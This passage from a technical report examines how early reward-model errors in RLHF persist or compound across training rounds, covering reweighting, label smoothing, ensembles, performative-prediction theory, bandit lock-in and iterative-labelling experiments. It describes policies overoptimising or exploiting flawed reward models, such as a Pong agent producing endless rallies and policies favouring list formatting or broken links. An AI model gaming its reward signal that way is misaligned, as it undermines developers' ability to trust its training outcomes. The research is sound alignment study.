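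A reward model can also go wrong because it is too simple. Suppose answers improve with length up to 200 words and get worse after that, but the reward model can represent only "longer is better" or "longer is worse". If the first policy's answers are 50 to 150 words long, the reward model will learn that longer is better, even from unlimited correct labels. The policy then moves to 400-word answers, where longer is worse. More labels on the first policy's answers would fix early overfitting but not this error.

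*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes overoptimisation to this kind of mismatch. The proposed remedy is to refit the reward model to the old comparisons, giving each one the weight

[π(preferred) · π(rejected)] / [π₁(preferred) · π₁(rejected)]

where π is the current policy and π₁ the first one. If the share of lists has risen from 20% to 65%, a comparison of two lists counts 10.6 times as much as before, a mixed pair 1.4 times and a comparison of two plain answers 0.19 times. The method needs no new labels, but it can't create information about 400-word answers if the dataset contains none.

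In a summarisation test with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the method raised the win rate against reference summaries, as judged by a gold reward model, from 62.9% to 73.6%. Some of the gain came from moving the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy, which the method does in addition to applying the weights. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. To keep the weights stable, the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 10 into 1.002, although the ratios for long texts can be vastly larger than 10.

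Reweighting also doesn't correct wrong labels, and it can give them more weight. By concentrating weight on fewer comparisons, it increases the random error in the estimates that causes early overfitting.

### The primacy bias

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) describes a related problem. In one experiment, the researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. They collected 100 data points, updated the learning agent 100,000 times on them, and then resumed normal training. The agent hadn't recovered after almost a million further steps.

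A second experiment showed that an agent can gather adequate data later in training and still be unable to learn from it. Nikishin and colleagues took an agent that had performed poorly because it updated nine times per step and gave the data it had collected to a freshly initialised copy. The copy learned quickly and approached the best possible performance.

To fix this, they periodically reset some or all of the network's layers while keeping the data. On one set of robot-control tasks, this raised a standard agent's typical score from 501 to 656. Deleting the data as well greatly harmed performance.

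Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023), in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, studied a closer analogue of a reward model. Their agents trained partly on the predictions of a world model, a network that learns how the environment responds to actions. Updating the world model five times as often as usual clearly hurt performance, while the agent tolerated many more updates. In tests that updated the world model ten times as often as usual, resetting it helped on three of four simulated-robot tasks, but resetting the agent hurt performance. With a different algorithm, the researchers compared training with and without resets, using the best update rate for each. Resets raised the average score only from 765 to 786, with overlapping error ranges.

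How far this applies to preference learning depends on whether the reward model keeps its weights between rounds. If developers update the same network continually, heavy training on the first few hundred comparisons could plausibly make it worse at learning from later ones. A reward model that starts each round from a fresh copy of the language model doesn't carry over this damage. Reward models also learn from evaluators' labels, while the agents in these experiments learned partly from their own estimates of future reward, so one source of the problem is absent.

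Retraining from scratch still leaves the old labels in place. The agents' early data were limited but accurate, because the simulated environment calculated every reward correctly. Early comparisons can be wrong, and a fresh reward model will learn the same errors from them. Their influence depends on how much new evidence arrives. If lists win three out of three mixed pairs in the first round and ten out of twenty in the second, the gap that best fits the data falls from infinity after the first round to log(13/10), or 0.26, across all 23 pairs. With β = 0.2, that gap still raises the share of lists from 20% to 48%.

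Resetting therefore helps a network that has trouble learning, but it can't remove a mistake that the data still support. There is little direct evidence from language models. In the off-policy study, resetting the network that estimates future reward and its optimiser raised the win rate only from 59.6% to 60.0%, but that network isn't the reward model.

### Fewer passes and softer labels

Training on each comparison once limits how far any one label can move the scores. Zhu and colleagues explain this using a single update that starts from equal scores, after which each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In their three-response example, the best response has about 460 more wins than losses, so the third response scores far lower even if it wins its only comparison.

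The drawback of this protection is that it favors common responses over rare ones. By the same formula, a response that wins 55 comparisons and loses 45 gets a higher score than one that wins all five of its comparisons. The formula only roughly approximates a real pass, which consists of many updates.

Soft labels limit the gap more directly. If developers replace a label of 1, which means the preferred answer is certainly better, with 0.9, the best-fitting gap when one answer wins every comparison is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. Command A's reward model trained on soft labels in its second stage, with 0.999 for the most trusted comparisons and 0.5 for trusted ties. A label of 0.999 still allows a gap of 6.9. A fixed soft label also gives the same best-fitting gap after three wins out of three as after 3,000 out of 3,000.

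Iterative Data Smoothing, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, softens labels more when there is less evidence. After each pass, it sets

new label = (1 − m) × old label + m × the reward model's predicted probability

In the language-model experiments, m was 0.7. If the old label is 1 and the reward model gives the preferred answer a 55% chance, the new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.685. When a question has many comparisons, the scores approach the observed win rates before the labels have softened much. When it has few, the labels drift towards 0.5 first, and the gap between the answers' scores stays close to 0.

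With this method, the loss on held-out comparisons kept falling past the point where ordinary training started to overfit. Zhu and colleagues then trained policies with both reward models. The gold reward kept rising with the smoothed model, while the ordinary one led to overoptimisation within a few thousand steps. The conditions were favourable because the simulated evaluators' errors were random and followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

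Smoothing can also erase real preferences if it goes on too long. In Zhu and colleagues' equations, training settles only when every gap is 0 and every label is 0.5, so developers have to stop in time. The researchers restored the best version of the reward model after each pass. Smoothing also doesn't correct bias. If evaluators reliably favour lists, the reward model's predictions favour lists too, and the new labels preserve the mistake. The researchers attribute overfitting to random variation but acknowledge that bias may also contribute.

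### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

An ensemble is a set of reward models whose scores developers combine. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the main way to measure a reward model's uncertainty. The members usually differ in their random seeds, and sometimes each trains on a different resample of the data.

Suppose five members score a list 2.0, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and −0.3, and all score the plain answer 1.2. Averaging favours the list, which has a mean of 1.5. Worst-case scoring uses the lowest score, −0.3, and favours the plain answer. A third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. With a multiple of 0.5, the list scores 1.09, slightly below the plain answer. The last two rules are pessimistic because they lower a response's score when the members disagree about it.

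*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested all three rules on ensembles of five reward models. In best-of-N sampling with small reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when a quarter were wrong. With the noisy labels, averaging still led to overoptimisation, but the pessimistic rules didn't. To prevent overoptimisation during reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

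The larger gain with noisy labels makes sense if different members memorise different errors. But members that train on the same comparisons also share any chance patterns in them. If lists won all three of their mixed pairs, every member trains on only wins for lists. Resampling those pairs doesn't reveal the problem, because every resample also contains only wins. Resampling would help if lists had won 12 of 20, because the share of wins would vary between resamples.

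Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much error remains after averaging. For J members with equally large errors and an average correlation ρ between them, the variance of the average error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

where σ² is the variance of one member's error. Five members with independent errors reduce the variance to 20% of its original value. If the correlation is 0.5, five members reduce it only to 60%, and no number of members can bring it below 50%. Nor can disagreement reveal the shared part. If every member overrates lists by the same amount, their scores are exactly what they would be if lists really were that much better.

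Eisenstein and colleagues found such a shared error. In their helpfulness data, about 8% of preferred responses and about 8% of rejected ones were in list format, so the labels showed no obvious preference for lists. After reinforcement learning, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists, both when it was trained against an ensemble and when it was trained against three of the ensemble's five members individually. The members had generalized to new responses in the same wrong way. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also concludes, from a mathematical analysis, that training against an ensemble with a shared bias converges on the policy that suits the biased average.

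Ensembles of reward models work better when their members are more varied. When Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to choose among candidate summaries, the summaries chosen by a single model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model, and to 90% for ensembles whose members were each pretrained separately, which takes much more compute.

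Disagreement between reward models is also a better sign of low quality in unusual responses than in ordinary ones. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) measured the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and a gold reward model's score. The correlation was −0.05 on the starting policy's responses and −0.70 on responses generated to produce high uncertainty. Penalising disagreement may therefore add noise in the first round, before the policy has changed much, and become more useful later.

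A single reward model can also give pessimistic scores. One method subtracts a margin from each score, using a larger margin where there are fewer comparisons. This fails when the gap between two scores is infinite, because subtracting a finite margin leaves it infinite. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, the method overfitted just as ordinary training did.

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) instead repeatedly selected the response the reward model scored highest out of 64. They fine-tuned the model to lower that score relative to the scores of a reference policy's responses, while still requiring it to predict the original labels. Summarisation policies trained without a KL penalty had a 40.8% win rate against human-written summaries with the pessimistic reward model, compared with 7.2% with an ordinary one. With a KL penalty, however, the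 ordinary reward model reached 40.2%, so the method made the penalty unnecessary but barely improved the best result.

It also offers little protection when the first labels all happen to support the wrong preference. The reward model still has to fit those comparisons, so it remains confident in that preference, even though its scores become more conservative for responses it has no evidence about.

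## How an early error persists or grows from round to round

A reward model that has learned a chance preference in the first round can unlearn it if later comparisons contain enough evidence. Under the third and fourth premises of the compounding claim, that evidence shrinks because the policy moves towards what the reward model favours, and the next comparisons then contain fewer mixed pairs. An invented numerical example shows how much evidence is lost, and why the same error can fade under one training schedule and come to dominate the policy under another.

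### Two equally good styles

Suppose a policy answers in one of two styles, A and B, and uses each half the time. Evaluators have no preference between them. In the first round they label 20 pairs of answers. About half of the pairs, say ten, contain one answer in each style, and A wins seven of these by chance. One style or the other would win at least seven of the ten 34% of the time.

The score gap that best fits seven wins and three losses is ln(7/3), or 0.85. With β = 0.25, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.85/0.25), which is about 30, so the policy now uses A 97% of the time. The chance that two of its answers differ in style falls from 50% to 6%. On average, about 1.3 of the next 20 pairs contain both styles, and there is a 27% chance that none do.

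The new labels are unbiased, so on average they split evenly and pull the overall record towards a tie, but there are very few of them. After the second round, A has on average 7.6 wins against 3.6, and its share has fallen only to 95%. As the share falls, mixed pairs become more common and the correction speeds up. The share reaches 84% after five rounds and 69% after eight. With ten mixed pairs in every round, it would have reached 69% after four. The shortage of mixed pairs makes the error last about twice as long, but doesn't make it grow.

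Those figures describe the average case, and a single run varies more. One more win for A in the second round would raise its share to 98%, while one win for B would lower it to 90%. A win for the leading style changes the fitted gap less than a win for the other style, so chance doesn't increase the error on average.

The example assumes that the reward model fits the win rates exactly and learns from all the comparisons so far. It also assumes that training finds the best policy under the penalty, and that each round restarts from the original policy and keeps it as the reference. Twenty pairs is tiny for a whole dataset but plausible for one narrow kind of prompt. With 1,000 mixed pairs, a typical chance error would raise A's share only to about 56%.

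The result is very sensitive to β, even when the first batch of labels is identical. With β = 1, the same seven wins raise A's share to only 70%, and the next 20 pairs still contain about 8.4 mixed ones, so the fourth premise barely applies. With β = 0.1, the share reaches 99.98%, and at 20 pairs a round the developers would wait about 120 rounds for a single mixed pair.

### A slight lean, with restart and with carry-over

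Now suppose the evaluators choose A in 55% of mixed pairs, although neither style is better, and the reward model has enough labels to learn this rate accurately. The reward gap is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Labeling more mixed pairs would not remove it, because the evaluators would still favor A at the same rate.

With β = 0.25, a gap of 0.20 multiplies the odds of A by 2.23. If every round restarts from the original policy, A's share is 69% after the first round and stays there. If each round instead starts from the previous round's policy and uses it as the KL penalty's reference, the odds multiply by 2.23 every round and reach 55 to 1 after five, a share of 98%.

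| Share of style A after round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance lead of 7 to 3, restart | 97% | 95% | 93% | 89% | 84% |
| Chance lead of 7 to 3, carry-over | 97% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 55% lean, restart | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 55% lean, carry-over | 69% | 83% | 92% | 96% | 98% |

Repeating the penalised step t times with the same scores, as in the last row, has the same effect as taking it once with β divided by t. Five rounds at β = 0.25 therefore produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.05, so developers who chose 0.25 to limit how far the policy moves get a penalty only a fifth as strong as they intended.

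Carry-over worsens the chance error more than the lean. The error would have faded under restart, but with carry-over it becomes nearly irreversible. After two rounds A's share is 99.8%, and only about one in 14 batches of 20 pairs contains a mixed pair. The reward model's gap is shrinking slightly, but the policy keeps moving towards A because each round's update applies the remaining gap again.

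These results depend on updating the reference policy each round. If training starts from the last policy's weights but still penalises distance from the original policy, a fully trained policy with the 55% lean ends at 69% again. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the starting weights matter too. Wolf and colleagues, whose experiments favoured restarting, updated the starting weights and the reference together when they carried policies over.

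### Stable models and optimal models

The two-style example is a case of a general problem, in which a model's predictions change the data that developers use to retrain it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its standard mathematical form. Its opening example is a bank that predicts a borrower will default and therefore charges high interest, which makes the default more likely.

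Write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[loss(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

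Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. In one version, the coin lands heads with probability 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2θ, and the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ. Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at 0.25, where the predicted and actual probabilities of heads are both 75%. Squared loss is lowest at θ = 0.33. The model then overestimates the probability of heads, predicting 83% when the true rate is 77%, but the higher prediction makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

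Wolf and colleagues apply these definitions to RLHF in an appendix. Here the model is the reward model, and the data are responses from a policy trained against it. A reward model is stable if developers can train a policy on it, collect new comparisons of that policy's responses, refit the reward model and get the same one. In this sense, a stable reward model isn't overoptimised, because it fits the responses that optimisation produces.

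The coin example also shows why performative optimality is an odd goal for a reward model. The model's loss measures how well it predicts evaluators' choices. It could achieve a very low loss by leading the policy to write pairs in which one answer is obviously worse, since those choices are easy to predict. Developers want good responses, but the definition of performative optimality doesn't include response quality.

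### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- The loss is smooth, meaning that its slope changes gradually as the data or the parameters change. L is the limit on how fast the slope changes.
- The loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount γ. This gives every dataset one clearly best model.
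- The data respond only mildly to the model. If the parameters move by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most s, measured by how far one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other. The theorem requires s < γ/L.

Each retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most sL/γ. If that factor is 0.5, an initial error falls below 1% of its original size in seven rounds. Retraining therefore corrects the early error, and the starting point has no lasting influence.

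Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining alternates forever between predicting 1 and predicting 0. The reward model described earlier, which can represent only "longer is better" or "longer is worse", could also alternate. If the developers refit it only to the policy's new, overlong answers, it learns that longer is worse, and the error changes direction as the policy goes back to writing too little.

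If a system doesn't meet one of the conditions, it isn't guaranteed to converge, but it won't necessarily diverge. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also notes that even when convergence is guaranteed, it takes infinitely many rounds to complete, so in practice developers stop when the updates become small.

### Why policy optimisation breaks the third condition

Wolf and colleagues conclude that reward models generally fail the third condition, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the optimal policy. In the two-style example, a small change in the score gap changes A's share by up to 1/(4β) times that amount. At β = 0.25, a change of 0.01 in the gap moves the share by at most one percentage point. At β = 0.01, the same change can move it from 50% to 73%. Wolf and colleagues set their penalty at 0.0001, where a gap of 0.001 would take A from 50%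 to 99.995% if training reached the optimum. Their policies trained for only 6,000 steps, so they presumably moved less than that.

The KL penalty keeps the best policy from jumping, since 1/(4β) is finite for any positive β, but this limit is large. Choosing the single highest-scoring response, which corresponds to no penalty, produces jumps. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a medical example in which physicians treat everyone whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. A tiny change in a prediction near the threshold determines whether the patient receives treatment, and therefore what the next dataset records.

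Losing mixed pairs also weakens the second condition. Only mixed pairs make the loss depend on the gap between A and B, so when their share falls from 50% to 6%, the curvature of the average loss falls by a factor of eight. Optimising the policy therefore raises s and lowers γ, and both changes make s < γ/L harder to satisfy. Adding a penalty on large scores to the reward model's loss would restore some curvature, but would also pull real preferences towards zero.

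Even so, a large shift in the policy's responses doesn't necessarily distort what the reward model learns. In the example with the 55% lean, the reward model should learn a gap of 0.20 whether the policy uses A half the time or 98% of the time, because the mixture of styles doesn't affect how evaluators judge a mixed pair. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves a general version of this. With unlimited data, a model flexible enough to fit each kind of input separately has the same best fit however often each kind occurs, as long as none disappears.

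A feedback loop that changes only the mix of responses can therefore cause a lasting error in the reward model if there are too few comparisons of some kind, as with the lost mixed pairs, or if the reward model is too simple to fit all the responses at once. Any other lasting error has to come from evaluators' judgements that are biased or that change in response to the policy.

### When a stable model is a bad one

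Convergence shows only that a model fits the data its own use generates. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) compares stable models to people in an echo chamber, who keep finding their ideas confirmed. The paper proves that the only stable model can be the worst possible one, even when all three conditions hold.

A simple example shows how their proof works. A model has one parameter, θ, between −1 and 1. Its loss is −θz + θ²/2, and using it produces the data point z = 0.75θ. The best fit to that data point is 0.75θ, so each retraining shrinks the parameter by a quarter and the model converges to 0. But the model's loss on the data it produces is −0.25θ², which is lowest at −1 and 1 and highest at 0. A developer who started with one of the best models and kept retraining it would therefore end up with the worst. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that the distance between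 stable and optimal models has an upper limit, but in this example the limit is 1.5, which is too large to rule out any model.

Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, found a similar failure in a simpler setting, where the model predicts a number and the prediction affects the outcome. Retraining finds the best model if the prediction shifts only the average outcome, but settles on a worse one if the prediction also changes the spread of outcomes. When raising the prediction by one unit raises both the average and the spread by half a unit, the model that retraining settles on has twice the loss of the best one. Retraining misses the better model because it fits the current data without accounting for how a different prediction would reduce the spread.

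A reward model can also be stable because the batches are too small to reveal its mistake. Suppose evaluators prefer B in 60% of mixed pairs. A would still win at least seven of the first ten about 5% of the time, and the policy might then write almost nothing but A. The next batch would contain no evidence against the reward model, so refitting would leave it unchanged. With unlimited labels, even a very rare B would eventually expose the mistake. In the original example, where the two styles are equally good, the same lock-in would reduce variety for users but not quality.

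Limited batches cause a second problem even when the stable model is a good one. Kabra and Patel proved that a model retrained on a fixed number of new samples each round never fully converges. Each round adds new sampling error, and feedback carries part of the old error forward. If a fraction μ of each error passes into the next round's data, the average squared error levels off at 1/(1 − μ²) times what one batch would give without feedback. That factor is 1.3 when μ is 0.5 and 5.3 when μ is 0.9.

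Their remedies are to increase the number of samples over time, even very slowly, or to add a penalty that holds each new model closer to the last one and strengthens with every round. In their setting, the penalty gives round t a weight of about 1/t, much like averaging over all the rounds, so its effect is similar to training a reward model on all the comparisons to date. This penalty applies to the retrained model and is different from the KL penalty on the policy, which allowed the 55% lean to grow by holding each new policy close to the last one.

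### When evaluators' choices follow the reward model

So far, evaluators have judged each pair the same way whatever the policy was doing. For the reward model's error itself to keep growing, their choices have to respond to the policy. Hardt's equations cover this case. If the log-odds of a choice are a fixed part g plus c times the model's current score, then retraining with unlimited data gives

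new gap = g + c × old gap

Here g could be the evaluators' own preference between the styles, and c measures how strongly the current reward model influences their choices, for instance because they have come to expect the style it favours. Hardt doesn't discuss evaluators who compare responses, so this use of the equation is an illustration.

The chance error of 0.85 is between two styles that evaluators originally liked equally, so g = 0. If c = 0.5, the gap falls to 0.42 and then 0.21 as retraining corrects the mistake. If c = 1, the gap stays at 0.85. If c = 1.2, it grows to 1.02, 1.22 and 1.46. The boundary between correction and amplification is c = 1, where evaluators fully adopt the reward model's preference.

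Weaker influence can still inflate a bias. If evaluators lean towards A by 0.20 and c is 0.5, the reward model's gap rises from 0.20 towards 0.20/(1 − 0.5), or 0.40. With β = 0.25, a policy that restarts every round would then use A 83% of the time instead of 69%. The reward model's predictions would still fit the evaluators' choices perfectly.

Hardt's main, more optimistic argument is that retraining can recover a weak "stable signal", one that doesn't depend on the model, even when the model's own influence is much stronger. Suppose a platform displays videos more prominently when it predicts longer viewing times, and this prominence affects actual viewing time three times as strongly as a video's quality does. Ordinary retraining would triple any error each round. A strong enough penalty on large predictions can instead shrink the error to 3/7 of its previous size each round. The predictions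 then settle at a quarter of the quality signal, so they are too small but still rank the videos correctly by quality.

Rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round also works, however strong the positive feedback is. If 90% of a click comes from the ranking and 10% from quality, a measure of the angle between the predictions and the quality signal shrinks by at least 10% per round, so it halves within seven rounds.

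This may offer little reassurance for preference learning. A constant bias among evaluators is part of the stable signal, so the process would recover quality and bias combined. When two styles are equally good, there is no signal to recover. Recovering the right order also isn't enough for a policy trained with a KL penalty, because whether it uses a style 60% or 99% of the time depends on the size of the reward gap. The proofs also assume unlimited data in each round, which rules out the problem of missing mixed pairs.

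Hardt also shows that keeping old data can slow correction in language models trained on a mixture of human text and text from earlier models. If each new dataset is 10% human text and 90% text from the latest model, the model's deviation from the human text shrinks by 10% a round. With no human text, the deviation doesn't change. If developers instead keep all the old data and add equal amounts of human and model text each round, the deviation falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

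Pooling comparisons dilutes an error in much the same way. In the two-style example, the fitted gap is roughly 8 divided by the total number of mixed pairs. Discarding the old comparisons would remove A's four extra wins at once. But the reward model would then learn from only one or two mixed pairs, and a single label could produce an infinite gap.

### Greedy learners in bandit problems

Research on bandit problems shows more starkly how early bad luck can become permanent. Here, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and must learn their average payoffs by trying them. A greedy learner always chooses the arm with the best record so far and never tries another just to learn about it.

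Suppose two arms each give a reward of 1 or 0, and the chance of a 1 is 0.8 for the first arm and 0.6 for the second. The learner tries each once. With probability 0.12, the better arm returns 0 and the worse one returns 1. The better arm's average is then 0, and the worse arm's average can fall but never reach 0, so a greedy learner, which always picks the arm with the highest average, never tries the better arm again. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) cites this as the classic example of greedy failure.

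More initial tries help less than one might expect. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved that the learner's chance of getting stuck on the worse arm is roughly proportional to the difference between the two average payoffs. This is much larger than the chance that the better arm fails on every initial try, which shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) outlines the reason. The better arm only has to finish its initial tries with an average somewhat below the worse arm's true payoff. If the worse arm's running average then stays above that level, the learner never returns to the better arm.

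Slivkins and colleagues worked out exactly when a greedy learner can get stuck, for problems with finitely many possible reward functions. The cause is what they call a decoy, a false reward function that gives the correct payoff for the option it ranks highest. Suppose lists are worth 0.6 and prose 0.8, but the learner estimates 0.6 for lists and 0.4 for prose. It chooses lists and keeps observing 0.6, as predicted. Because it no longer tries prose, it gets no data that would correct its estimate.

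If no decoy exists, a greedy learner eventually succeeds. For example, if the learner knows that the two payoffs add up to 1.4, it can infer from a payoff of 0.6 for lists that prose is worth 0.8. Greedy learners also do well when payoffs follow a linear formula and the situations they face are diverse enough, because different situations lead them to try different arms. Reward models may benefit similarly, since a policy that writes lists for recipes might still write prose for condolence letters, and comparisons involving that prose could correct a general preference for lists. But with less restrictive assumptions about how payoffs vary between situations, Slivkins and colleagues found that greedy learners can fail in almost every case. They also warn that the chance of getting stuck may be very small.

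Learning from comparisons is harder in one respect. A learner that observes payoffs and always chooses lists still learns what lists are worth, but a policy that always writes lists produces no mixed pairs, so its comparisons don't show even that. Knowing that the two payoffs add up to 1.4 would therefore not help.

### How much the KL penalty prevents lock-in

Unlike greedy bandit learners, policies trained with a KL penalty never entirely stop producing a response that the reference policy can produce. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to prove that following the current reward estimates works without deliberate exploration. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty gives every response at least exp(−1/β) times its reference probability. Style B, which starts at 50%, would therefore keep a share of at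 least 0.9% when β = 0.25.

Because of this minimum, the total reward lost while learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so mistakes become rarer. But the bound also contains the factor exp(1/β), which is about 55 at β = 0.25 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. The method also draws one response in each pair from the reference policy. In the two-style example, that alone would keep half of all pairs mixed, however strongly the current policy favoured A.

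*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) draws both responses from the current policy and proves a stronger result for a narrower goal. It counts only the reward lost by picking the response that the reward model ranks highest, and shows that the expected total loss stays finite however long training continues. The reward model can thus identify the best response while training is still refining the policy's exact probabilities. The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the true rewards, that the reward model can represent those rewards, and that the best response leads all others by a fixed margin. The result therefore doesn't cover biased evaluators or two equally good styles.

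In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) analysed online DPO with only two possible responses, one of which the reference policy rarely produces. They proved that when β is small, the policy can remain clearly worse than the best one for at least ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds, with a probability that doesn't shrink as β does. Each round is a single comparison, so the bound is about 260 comparisons at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. The labels are unbiased, and the policy fails because it almost never produces the better response.

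These results are compatible because a KL penalty towards a fixed reference prevents permanent lock-in but still allows a long delay before an early error is corrected. The possible delay grows exponentially as β shrinks. The protection also depends on the reference staying fixed, as it does in both Wu and colleagues' and Kang's methods. If each round's model becomes the next round's reference, the minimum probability that the penalty guarantees each response shrinks every round. At β = 0.25, that minimum is about 2% of the response's original probability after one round, but only two billionths of it after five.

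## Evidence that new rounds of labels correct early errors

Policies are usually better when developers collect labels in rounds than when they collect them all at once. Dong and colleagues describe the advantage as large and widely reported. If early errors generally compounded, we would expect collecting labels in rounds to produce worse policies, because each extra round could amplify those errors. A policy can still improve overall while one undesirable behavior gets worse, so it matters which errors the new labels correct.

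### Labels collected throughout training

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried collecting every comparison at the start of training, before the agent had learned to play. The resulting reward model captured only part of the true reward, and training on it could produce bizarre behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

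The labels in the Pong test were all correct, because they came from a simulated evaluator that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The problem is probably that clips from early in training contain many missed balls and few winning shots. Later comparisons can add information about winning shots, since the evaluator would prefer a clip in which the agent scores to a clip of an endless rally. The result is therefore good evidence that new labels supply missing information, but it doesn't show that they correct a mistaken preference.

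The same researchers did worry that early mistakes could last. For the Atari games, they trained the reward model for 200 passes over the first labels before the agent started learning, to reduce the chance that the agent would irreversibly learn a bad policy. They also collected labels fastest at the beginning. To limit overfitting, they adjusted a penalty on large weights so that the loss on held-out comparisons stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

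Human evaluators could also train agents in this loop. On most Atari games, 5,500 human labels did as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. The formula for random flips gives a ratio of 5,500 to 3,300 at an error rate of about 11%, although Christiano and colleagues note that disagreement between contractors and their uneven pace of work may also have contributed. Evaluators' errors thus seem to have slowed learning without misdirecting it. But each game had only one run with human labels, and in Qbert the agent never learned to beat the first level.

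More labels help only if the agent does something worth comparing, because evaluators can't reward behaviour that appears in none of the clips they see. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used a similar loop with up to 6,800 labels, 500 of them collected at the start. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that require a lot of exploration, agents made no progress from preference labels alone. In a third game, Hero, extra labels didn't help. Recordings of human play greatly improved results in all three. In Qbert, an agent with such recordings and 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no recordings.

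### Weekly retraining with human evaluators

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers applied the same idea to a language model with 52 billion parameters. They first split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, the reward model used in training began to score the policy higher than the other did. The researchers suspected that reward models were unreliable on high-scoring responses because the training data contained so few of them.

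To address this, they collected comparisons of the newest policies' responses, added them to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They repeated this roughly every week for about five weeks. Evaluators clearly preferred the resulting policy to one trained without the new comparisons, but the preferred policy was also trained with about 20% more data and better settings.

A controlled experiment removed both of these advantages. One policy's reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's responses. The other policy's reward model learned from the same number of comparisons, split evenly between responses from the initial model, best-of-N sampling and the retrained policies. Evaluators clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the improvement didn't come only from having more labels.

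However, best-of-N sampling supplied half of the newer comparisons, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly rounds. The researchers also think their evaluators probably improved during the project, which would have made the later labels better for reasons unrelated to the policy. They excluded comparisons in which the evaluator expressed only the weakest preference, which are the ones where people contradict themselves most.

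The final reward model still overestimated how much training had improved the policy. A significant part of the discrepancy came from a difference in prompts. During training, the policy continued conversations that other models had started, while evaluators held their own conversations with it.

Some errors came from the evaluators, who did little fact-checking and often preferred responses containing broken web links. More comparisons from the same people would presumably have trained the reward model to score such links highly even more reliably.

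Another early error was that many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. For the harmlessness data, evaluators had picked the more harmful of two responses, so the labels showed what to avoid but not how to respond well. The researchers partly solved this by training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, rather than by collecting new labels. The weekly rounds collected no harmlessness comparisons.

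### Four rounds with a simulated evaluator

Wolf and colleagues ran a more systematic test with much smaller models. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or, in some experiments, 160 million. In each round, the policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose between them, and a new reward model trained on the comparisons for five passes. Such small batches and repeated passes make early overfitting likely, so this is a reasonably hard test of whether later rounds can correct it.

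They ran four rounds and repeated most configurations with eight random seeds. One configuration, which restarted the policy each round and used only the latest comparisons and reward model, had four seeds. During training they regularly measured the policy's gold score on 2,000 new instructions. The experiments varied three parts of the process:

| Design choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
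| Which comparisons to train on | Latest round, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all rounds pooled | Pooling worked best |
| Which reward model to use | Latest, average score, lowest score, or averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Where to start the policy | Original policy, last round's policy, or a point between | The original was most reliable |

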